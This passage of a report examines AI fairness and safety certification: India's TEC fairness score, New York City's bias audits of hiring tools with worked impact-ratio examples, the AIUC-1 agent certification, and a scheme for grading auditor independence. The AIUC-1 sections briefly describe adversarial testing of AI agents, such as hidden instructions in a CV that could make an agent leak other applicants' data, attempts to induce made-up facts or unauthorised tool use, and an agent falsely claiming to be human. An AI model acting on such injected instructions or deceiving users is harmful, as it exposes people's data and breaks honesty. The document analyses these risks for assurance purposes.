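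The proposals were at an early stage in September 2025, when Agarwal and Nene described certification in India as "evolving" and named no rated product. More than three years after TEC released the standard, there seems to be no public record of a product being rated.

The software industry opposed third-party assessment from the start. BSA's *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment* (2023) asked TEC to endorse self-assessment instead. BSA is a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Workday and ServiceNow, so it represents companies that might receive poor ratings. It argued that AI auditors had no professional body to train or govern them, that the quality of audits would probably depend on their price, and that auditors might misuse personal data. The Delve allegations suggest that BSA had a good point about price, but they are also a reason to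 doubt what companies say about themselves. BSA also objected that the draft would let regulators in some sectors require third-party certification, which would make a voluntary standard compulsory for some vendors.

### When one number is useful

A single score is easy to put in a contract or a public list, and a low one gives a vendor a reason to improve. Other bodies may adopt the idea. Agarwal and Nene say that a draft from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, lists the bias index and the fairness score as metrics for voice chatbots.

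The scores are comparable only if assessors use the same attributes, groups, metrics and test data. That would be hard to arrange for every hiring tool in India, but a ministry could do it for a single tender. It could test all the bidders' software on the same past applicants, reject any product with a gap above a fixed limit, and use the score only to rank the rest. With a limit of ten percentage points, the ranking software in the example would be rejected because of its results for caste, despite its score of 0.91.

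## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, whereas India's standard is voluntary and a vendor that expects a poor rating can choose not to seek one. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use these tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has compared the tool's results by sex and race within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the figures.

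The city enacted the law in late 2021. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) announced that enforcement would begin on 5 July 2023, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The auditor calculates the figures and the employer posts them, but nobody issues a certificate, so readers judge the results themselves.

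### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer:

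- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors

Suppose the university from the earlier examples is in New York City. It decides whom to interview by combining the ranking software's score (40%), exam results (35%) and a recruiter's opinion (25%). The law covers the software because its score carries the most weight. If the score counted for 35% and exam results for 40%, the law would no longer apply, even though the same software would still be ranking the same people.

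The duties fall on employers and employment agencies. Wright and colleagues point out that the city can regulate employers in its area but not vendors elsewhere. The vendor usually holds the model and its training data, and the law doesn't require the vendor to undergo an audit, so the university would have to persuade it to cooperate.

The auditor must be independent, which Wright and colleagues describe as having no financial stake in the company or the audit's outcome. The audit fee evidently doesn't count, so these auditors depend on their clients for income, much as SOC 2 auditors do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also don't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

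The employer posts the summary in the employment section of its website. The summary must include the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Employers must give candidates ten business days' notice, according to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI agents. DLA Piper says the notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

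DLA Piper also mentions a right to "opt out", which allows a candidate only to ask for a different process. The employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree, so a candidate who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

The calculation depends on whether the tool selects people or gives them scores:

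selection rate = number selected from the group ÷ number of applicants from the group

scoring rate = number from the group who score above the median ÷ number from the group who receive a score

The median is the middle score of everyone in the sample. The auditor then compares the groups:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

Suppose the ranking software selects 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women.

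| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 500 | 400 |
| Selected | 200 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The law sets no pass mark, so the university could publish the 0.75 and keep using the software. According to DCWP guidance quoted by Wright and colleagues, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply, but different agencies enforce them.

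Most readers still compare the ratio with 0.8, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under those guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal laws against job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a lower ratio may be able to justify it, for instance by showing that its criteria are relevant to the job, and an employer with a higher ratio can still lose a lawsuit.

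The university would reach 0.8 by selecting eight more women. But the rule doesn't account for how many people applied. If the software had no underlying tendency to favour either sex, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance in about one in 500 audits. With a tenth as many applicants, it would arise by chance in about a third of audits.

The scoring rate can hide a gap between groups among the highest scorers. DCWP first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias because both ignore most of the distribution. Suppose the software scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups' scoring rates are equal. If the university interviews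 only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the interview rates are 18% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of about 0.11. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits and would have to perform the calculation they criticised.

### Combined categories and small groups

The auditor has to report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The federal reporting categories that the law borrows have two sexes and seven racial and ethnic groups, so a complete audit contains 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 impact ratios. The combinations can expose a problem that the simpler comparisons hide:

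| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.70 |

Women have a selection rate of 34%, against 40% for men, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.85. Both are above 0.8, and only the combined categories of race and sex show that Black women account for the whole gap. Requiring these categories is a strength of the law, because the other schemes leave the choice of groups largely to the vendor or the assessor.

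More combinations also mean smaller groups. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a sample of 900 people, a group of 20 is just large enough to include. If its members had the same 40% chance of selection as the most selected group, its ratio would still fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. The 2% rule therefore prevents some false alarms, but Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios under it, mostly for Indigenous groups. Employers could instead publish every ratio with a confidence interval, as India's Nishpaksh tool does for its metrics.

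The law also leaves out age and disability. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of auditors by Lara Groves and colleagues, also examined public comments on the draft rules and traced this omission partly to industry lobbying, according to a later review of the audits. A tool that rejected everyone over 60 could still have an impact ratio of 1 for every group in its audit. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit over a system that automatically screened out older applicants.

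### Whose applicants are in the data

That later review, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), is the most thorough study of the audits themselves. It covers every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. There were 116 audits in 44 reports, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which wants stricter rules, but the team has published its data and code so that others can check the figures.

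About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning the tool's results for real candidates. The data may come from several employers that use the same tool, and pooling it can hide the results at any one of them. Suppose the university's 900 applicants are pooled with 5,000 men and 4,000 women from other employers, where the software selected 40% of each group. The overall selection rates would be 40% for men and 39% for women. The university could then publish a ratio of 0.98, although the ratio among its own applicants was 0.75.

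Readers often can't tell when this has happened. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share results from the same analyses. The rules may well allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue would reasonably assume that the company's report described hiring at JetBlue.

If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, as auditors did in 16% of reports. Some audits used a random number generator to score invented applicants. In a large sample, random scores give every group similar results however biased the tool is, so these audits didn't test the tool itself. The researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the remaining 9% of reports.

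Missing information on applicants is a more common problem. Many people don't state their sex or race on an application, and 83% of the audits disclosed that some of this information was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference it could make. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* other applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

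*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. In the university's case, 100 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate between 24% and 44%. If the men's rate stayed at 40%, the impact ratio could range from 0.60 to 1.10.

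By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the method's assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure would fall to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 38 of the university's 100 unknown applicants, the ratio for women would be between 0.65 and 0.90, on the same assumption about men.

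The law divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. Some reports also gave selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table. One auditor told readers whether each tool had "passed", though the law has no such category, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything.

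### What students found on employers' websites

Wright and colleagues studied whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
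| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had both documents. The students described the search as frustrating, and they often went through 17 or more pages of a website without success. They found relevant material in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. The researchers also emailed the employers, and found two of the 18 reports only by doing so. The notice figures are probably too low, because an employer may send the notice after someone applies, and the students didn't apply for any jobs.

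The results in the reports were surprisingly good. Several employers had posted the same report, leaving 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* gave a different picture. In a companion study, Wright and colleagues report that people in the industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

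If employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, the public reports make hiring tools look fairer than they are. There is some direct evidence of withholding. One employer removed its report before the Cornell study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer may simply have stopped using the tool, and it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

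Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their collection, which was larger than Cornell's. In the Cornell study, 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of audits and the second a share of individual ratios. The Cornell reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of all reports of that length would contain at least one. The 53% is therefore not strong evidence that half of all hiring tools discriminate.

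### One problem or at least 17

The New York State Comptroller's office audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In its December 2025 report, 2024-N-6, the office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

State auditors re-examined 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed and found at least 17 potential violations, where DCWP had found one problem. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the potential violations concerned the quality of the companies' bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Both writers work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the reports in the Gerchick collection and could gain customers if enforcement became stricter.

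The 32 companies were also some of the most cooperative in the city. Their names came from Cornell and ACLU publications on employers that had posted audits, so the comparison doesn't cover companies that had posted none. The 17 violations are only potential ones, since nobody has established how many a full investigation would confirm, and one company may account for several. Still, DCWP could have used its formal workbook for such reviews and consulted the city's technology office. According to DLA Piper, it did neither, which makes the state auditors' count more believable than the department's.

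DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period under review, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The number of complaints is probably low mainly because few applicants know enough to complain. Someone who never sees a notice can't easily tell that an algorithm was involved. Misdirected calls can't be the main reason, because if 75% of real complaints were also lost, people would have made only about eight in total.

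### The department's reply and what changed in 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point isn't very persuasive, because the agency had barely looked for non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of published audits, checks that employers repeat their audits every year, and live demonstrations of the tools.

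The department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had identified. Its refusal to fully investigate those potential violations is the hardest to understand, because the auditors had already done much of the work. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law didn't let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it did.

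The department's general approach then changed under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In earlier testimony, DCWP had described an "education-first approach" to Local Law 144. DCWP (2026) told a budget hearing that it had begun the year with a "compliance blitz" of notices to various industries. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

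It is unclear whether any of this has led to a fine under Local Law 144 or a change in its rules. In May, council members proposed a separate AI watchdog office. According to Hoodline, it would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement. The office wouldn't by itself change which tools need an audit.

### A missing audit proves very little

Even with better enforcement, employers would still decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which is its central weakness. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell why an employer has posted no audit. The employer may not use an automated hiring tool, or may give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be waiting for an auditor, unaware of the law, or hiding a bad result.

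The 5% figure from the Cornell study is therefore easy to mistake for a compliance rate. If 16 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool, the 14 that posted audits would represent nearly full compliance, but if 53 did, only about a quarter would have complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and no outsider could check. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

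Missing reports of repeat audits are ambiguous in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of them. The other 12 employers may have broken the law or stopped using the tool, or the researchers may have missed the new reports.

Employers also have a financial reason to interpret the law narrowly. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuous violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, and only if it were detected. But publishing a ratio of 0.75 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that could cost far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may consider not publishing the safer choice. The difference in risk depends on how actively federal agencies and private lawyers bring such cases.

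They propose that the law should cover any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. The university could then not avoid an audit by changing a percentage. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. The city could also make a smaller but helpful change by requiring every large employer to file a yearly statement, for most only a line long, on whether it uses automated scores in hiring and for what. An employer that used such a tool but wrote "no" would have made a false statement, which is much easier to prove than a misjudgement about weights.

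### What the published ratios made visible

Despite these faults, the law has made more fairness results public than the voluntary schemes have. Before July 2023, such figures would normally have come out only if someone brought a discrimination case. During the rule-making, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law's purpose as making employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers.

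The audits also report each ratio separately instead of combining them into one score, as India's standard does, so researchers could look for patterns. In the Gerchick collection, every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a selection or scoring rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other 59% showed no clear trend. Given the pooling and the missing data, these results don't establish how common racial bias is in hiring software, but they suggest that a buyer who asks a vendor only about differences between women and men would miss the low ratios.

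The fixed formulas also helped, because every auditor had to report the same few numbers. Outsiders could put 116 audits from 11 auditors into one dataset and spot the impossible ratios, which they couldn't have done with written opinions. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) treats the required tests as a minimum that auditors can exceed. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by a group that carries out these audits, adds criteria on governance and risk assessment to the impact ratios.

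The law may also have changed what employers do before anyone reads an audit. Wright and colleagues think its main benefit is that employers have to stop, measure their results and discuss whether they need the tool. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided such tools even without enforcement. One company told the Cornell researchers that it uses them for jobs elsewhere but not in New York City.

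It is hard to know whether applicants to that company are better off. Its recruiters may be more or less fair than the software, and no law requires an employer to publish impact ratios for human decisions. An applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.85 therefore has nothing to compare it with. Many employers could calculate the ratio for their recruiters' decisions from their own records, since the formula is the same for people and software.

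## AIUC-1: certifying AI agents by attacking them

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating other software, instead of only producing an answer or a score. If the vendor turned its ranking software into an agent, it might read CVs, email the applicants it selected and book their interviews. A New York bias audit could compare how often the agent selected applicants from different groups, but would not show whether a sentence hidden in a CV could make the agent reveal other applicants' data.

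AIUC-1 is a private standard for failures of this kind. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to sell standards, audits and insurance together (Goldman, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, 2025). It has since raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

### Six domains and 51 requirements

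In July 2026, AIUC sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and attached the text of its standard. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists 51 requirements in force. Six require outside experts to test the agent at least every three months.

| Domain | Requirements | Quarterly outside tests | Example of a requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
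| Data and privacy | 8 | None | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Resistance to attacks | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful output; off-topic output; other risks that the vendor has listed | Test the agent internally before releasing a major change |
| Reliability | 4 | Made-up facts; unauthorised use of tools | Limit how many transactions the agent can make |
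| Accountability | 15 | None | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | None | Guard against use in cyberattacks |

Some requirements are mandatory only for agents with certain abilities. For example, *Third-party testing of tool calls* applies to agents that automate actions, according to myctrl.tools' unofficial copy of the standard. Other requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review. Each requirement has core controls, worded with "should", and many also have supplemental controls, worded with "may".

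A certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must pass quarterly tests to keep it, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Mindgard sells AI testing software and has an interest in persuading vendors to test more often. Still, the quarterly tests are an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001. If a vendor replaces the model inside its agent the day after a test, an outsider will test the new version within about three months, whereas a management-system auditor might not return for a year and might not run the product at all. But AIUC has published no procedure for a failed retest, so a buyer can't tell how long a vendor may keep its certificate while it fixes the problem.

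### Disclosure, transparency and bias in the text

Four requirements relate most directly to transparency and fairness.

| Requirement | Core evidence | Supplemental |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI disclosure (E016) | Screenshots, transcripts or recordings of notices in text and voice; labels on AI-generated media; a notice when the agent acts on its own; its answer to "Are you AI?" | None |
| Transparency policy (E017, optional) | Documents on the system's characteristics, the origin of its data and its behaviour | Rules for sharing those documents with outsiders |
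| Preventing harmful output (C003) | Filters that block biased, offensive or deceptive statements; limits on high-risk advice | Monitoring for discriminatory patterns; fairness checks |
| Outside tests for harmful output (C010) | A quarterly report with the tests, the results and any fixes | None |

The disclosure requirement is mandatory and suitably detailed. It closely resembles the criterion for the bank's chat assistant at the start of this report, and adds voice calls and automated actions. The evidence is much weaker than in the bank example, where the assessor opened 200 conversations. *Implement AI disclosure mechanisms*, from myctrl.tools, gives a screenshot of one transcript as typical evidence that the agent answers truthfully when someone asks whether it is an AI. If the agent claimed to be human in one conversation out of ten, a randomly chosen transcript would still look fine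 90% of the time, and a vendor that chose the transcript itself could pick a truthful one.

Vendors can leave out the transparency policy. Even a vendor that adopts it only has to write the documents, because the rules for sharing them are supplemental. Another requirement, B003, is that vendors limit what they publish about their models, training data and performance, since attackers could use the information. That is sensible for security, but a vendor could cite it to refuse a customer who asks for accuracy figures by group.

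AIUC-1 mostly treats bias as something offensive or prejudiced that an agent might say. C010 suggests benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Suppose the hiring agent writes politely to everyone but invites 40% of men and 30% of women to interviews. A test that examines its messages one at a time would find nothing harmful, because the gap appears only when someone compares the invitation rates.

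A vendor could have the quarterly tests cover the gap through C012, which covers other high-risk outputs in the vendor's own list of risks. If that list included "different decisions on CVs that differ only in the applicant's name", an outside tester could send the agent 1,000 such pairs and count the mismatches. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, this depends on the vendor setting itself a demanding rule.

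In AIUC's text, the Society domain has only two requirements, one on cyberattacks and the other on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mindgard's summary of the standard misleadingly says the domain covers biased automated decisions and unequal effects on groups.

### What the attacks can show

The tests put the agent through thousands of simulated attacks and awkward situations, many of them based on real incidents. Testers try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, produce harmful content or use a tool without permission. The auditor checks the remaining requirements by reviewing policies, contracts, screenshots and records. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1, says auditors also review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. This goes further than most of the schemes above.

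Mindgard puts the number of test scenarios at more than 5,000, but points out that many are variants of the same attack. Variants add less information than new attacks, because an agent that resists one will usually resist the others. Suppose the 5,000 consist of 100 attacks with 50 variants each, and the correlation between an agent's results on two variants of the same attack is 0.5. The usual formula for clustered samples gives an effective number of

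5,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 196

A clean result would then rule out a failure rate above about 1.5%, roughly the same limit as the 200 conversations with the bank's assistant could establish. That limit applies only to the attacks in the collection, and someone who invents a new attack can try it as often as they like.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the Safety and Society domains. The standard's text supports this for Society, where the core evidence for both requirements is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model. Neither the vendor nor the auditor has to test the agent. This is defensible because few software vendors could competently test for knowledge of weapons, but a vendor can weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it or changing its instructions. AIUC told the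 Financial Stability Board that an assessment of the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls.

Zeltser is only partly right about Safety. A document can satisfy the requirement to list risks, but three of the domain's 12 requirements call for outside tests. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman defended the scheme more broadly on a podcast. According to the episode summary, zeno.fm's *AIUC-1*, "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". The published requirements are less clear-cut. The vendor must commission tests, record the results and follow up on problems, but there is no maximum failure rate.

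### Who audits, who tests and who issues the certificate

Schellman, the first approved auditor for AIUC-1, collects evidence and writes the audit report, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, according to a Schellman press release (2026). Other auditors work in the same way. The British standards body BSI, which is unrelated to the German office with the same initials, audits only governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

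Splitting the work has some merit. An auditor who wants to please a client can't award the certificate alone, and AIUC has to review someone else's findings before it does. The arrangement would be stronger if AIUC's only job were to review and decide, as it is for an IEEE certifier. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) sets out a process of four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC's staff look for gaps between the vendor's practices and the standard.
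2. They help the vendor close those gaps, including by updating its policies and technical safeguards.
3. AIUC tests the agent.
4. The auditor evaluates the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

AIUC therefore tests safeguards that its own staff may have helped design. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from giving their clients this kind of advice. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor and has no conflicts of interest, but the vendor still chooses the auditor, as it does for SOC 2. The vendor also proposes which agent to certify. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", which gives vendors a lot of discretion in that choice.

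AIUC also approves the auditors. Sensiba's approval will remain provisional until it completes a "witness audit", in which someone watches the firm at work. Accreditation bodies for ISO certifiers use the same method, but they are separate from the certifiers. No comparable body seems to check whether AIUC's own tests are any good. Bramwell reported in October 2026 that AIUC is developing a certification with the AICPA, the accountants' body. This could help if it gave the AICPA a say in who may audit and how.

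### Insurance as an incentive

AIUC's main answer to worries about its independence is that it also sells insurance for agents. If it certified unsafe agents, the claims would cost it money. Chief executive Rune Kvist told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". Vendors whose agents pass the audit could get better terms, just as drivers pay less for insurance if their cars have airbags.

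AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument about the most capable AI systems. It proposes compulsory liability insurance because insurers would then risk their own money on their assessments. AIUC, however, is not a licensed insurer, according to Mindgard, which cites media reports. It designs and prices the policies and earns commission, some of which may depend on claims, while a partner such as Beazley carries the risk.

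Suppose a vendor pays a premium of $100,000, AIUC keeps 15%, and the vendor's AI agent causes a loss of $2 million. The insurer pays for the loss. AIUC might lose a bonus and, after enough bad years, its partnership with the insurer, but it would still have earned $15,000 from a policy that the certificate helped to sell. AIUC therefore has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to issue more certificates. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

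Insurance is also likely to improve security more than fairness. A company that loses customers' data usually finds out and can work out what the loss cost. When a hiring agent unfairly passes over an applicant, the applicant seldom knows it, as the two complaints in New York suggest, so the insurer may never receive a claim. Policies that excluded discrimination lawsuits would give AIUC no financial reason to look for bias.

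### What the public can learn about Fin

Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, holds an AIUC-1 certificate. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* tells the public that the standard covers security, safety and reliability, names its six domains, and describes customer-service risks such as data leakage. All of this would be true of any certified agent.

The details are in the audit report, which runs to about 100 pages according to the podcast summary. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* says the vendor receives this report and the test results, so a buyer would have to ask Intercom for them. Buyers can use AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board as a list of what to look for: the exact configuration the assessor examined, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, any open findings, and the changes that would require a new assessment. Zeltser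 also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Fin could resist every attack and still solve fewer problems for customers who write in their second language, much as Vienna's email classifier might have delayed messages from such writers. A buyer who cares about fairness also needs to know at least what share of cases Fin solves in each language, which Intercom could compare.

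### Grading the independence of an audit

Most professional rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. They use "substrate" to mean the technical parts an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools, safeguards and hosting.

| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
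| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal: who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same organisation | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Someone else, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access |
| Substrate: what do the auditor's AI and the agent share? | The same model, tools and hosting | Different model versions, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | At most a cloud provider | No AI components, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route |
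| Evidence: who could have altered it? | Anyone, including the agent | The company that runs the agent or its provider | Nobody without leaving a trace, once an outside witness has logged the signed record | Nobody, even before that, because secure hardware vouches for the software that made the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator-appointed auditor would score 3 on the first scale, but the audit would score 0 overall if the auditor relied on the agent's own account of its behaviour. The paper argues that anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs to defeat only the weakest safeguard.

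The second scale is the least familiar. Suppose an agent misses 10% of some kind of problem, and so does the AI system that audits it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1%. If the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, both miss

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

That comes to 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, it is 10%, so the second system adds nothing. If the hiring agent favoured a style of cover letter more common among men, an auditing system built on the same model might well favour it too. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones.

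AIUC-1 scores fairly low on these scales. It gets a 2 for principal because the auditor and AIUC are both separate from the vendor, which pays for the certification. Under the paper's rules, it can score no higher than 1 for substrate because AIUC's submission doesn't name any models used to write attacks or judge answers. Evidence gets a 1 where the auditor relies on logs that the vendor or its provider controls. AIUC-1 mentions tamper-evident logs, but only as a supplemental control. Read literally, the rules give a vendor's own screenshot a 0, and the whole certificate would score 0 if the mandatory disclosure requirement relied on one.

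A grade of 1 would meet the paper's provisional minimum for low-risk systems but not the minimum of 2 for high-risk ones, which presumably include hiring agents. The paper's calculations suggest that the difference could be large. An outside firm using the same model family as the agent would find and report about 9% of the problems that the agent missed when tricked by a hidden instruction. A firm with a different vendor's model, fixed rule-based checks and tamper-proof records would find 77%. These figures are based on assumed values rather than measurements, so they are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting results.

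AIUC could raise two of the grades without changing its business. The scheme would get a 2 for substrate if AIUC named its testing models, and if those models came from a different vendor than the agent's and used different tools. It would get a 2 for evidence if AIUC made signed, externally witnessed records a core requirement and stopped accepting plain screenshots. A 3 for principal would require someone other than the vendor to appoint and pay the auditor. An insurer with its own money at risk would be a natural candidate.

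The scales don't account for AIUC's commission on insurance or its help in closing gaps before the test. They also don't grade what the audit covers, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance". An audit with a 3 on every scale would still miss the hiring agent's preference for men if nobody counted the agent's invitations.

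## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

A vendor can sell hiring software without an AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although some buyers may reject it. From 2 December 2027, however, the European Union's AI Act will require vendors to complete a conformity assessment before launching software for ranking job applicants in the EU. In this procedure, the vendor shows that the product meets the Act's requirements. The Act doesn't require an outside assessor for hiring software, so the vendor assesses its own product.

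The Act came into force in August 2024. Its most detailed product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives recruitment, emotion recognition and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment.

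Vendors are the first to decide whether a system is high-risk. An Annex III system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only sorts incoming files by format. The vendor has to document its reasoning, give that documentation to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption, so the ranking software doesn't qualify.

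### Internal control or a notified body

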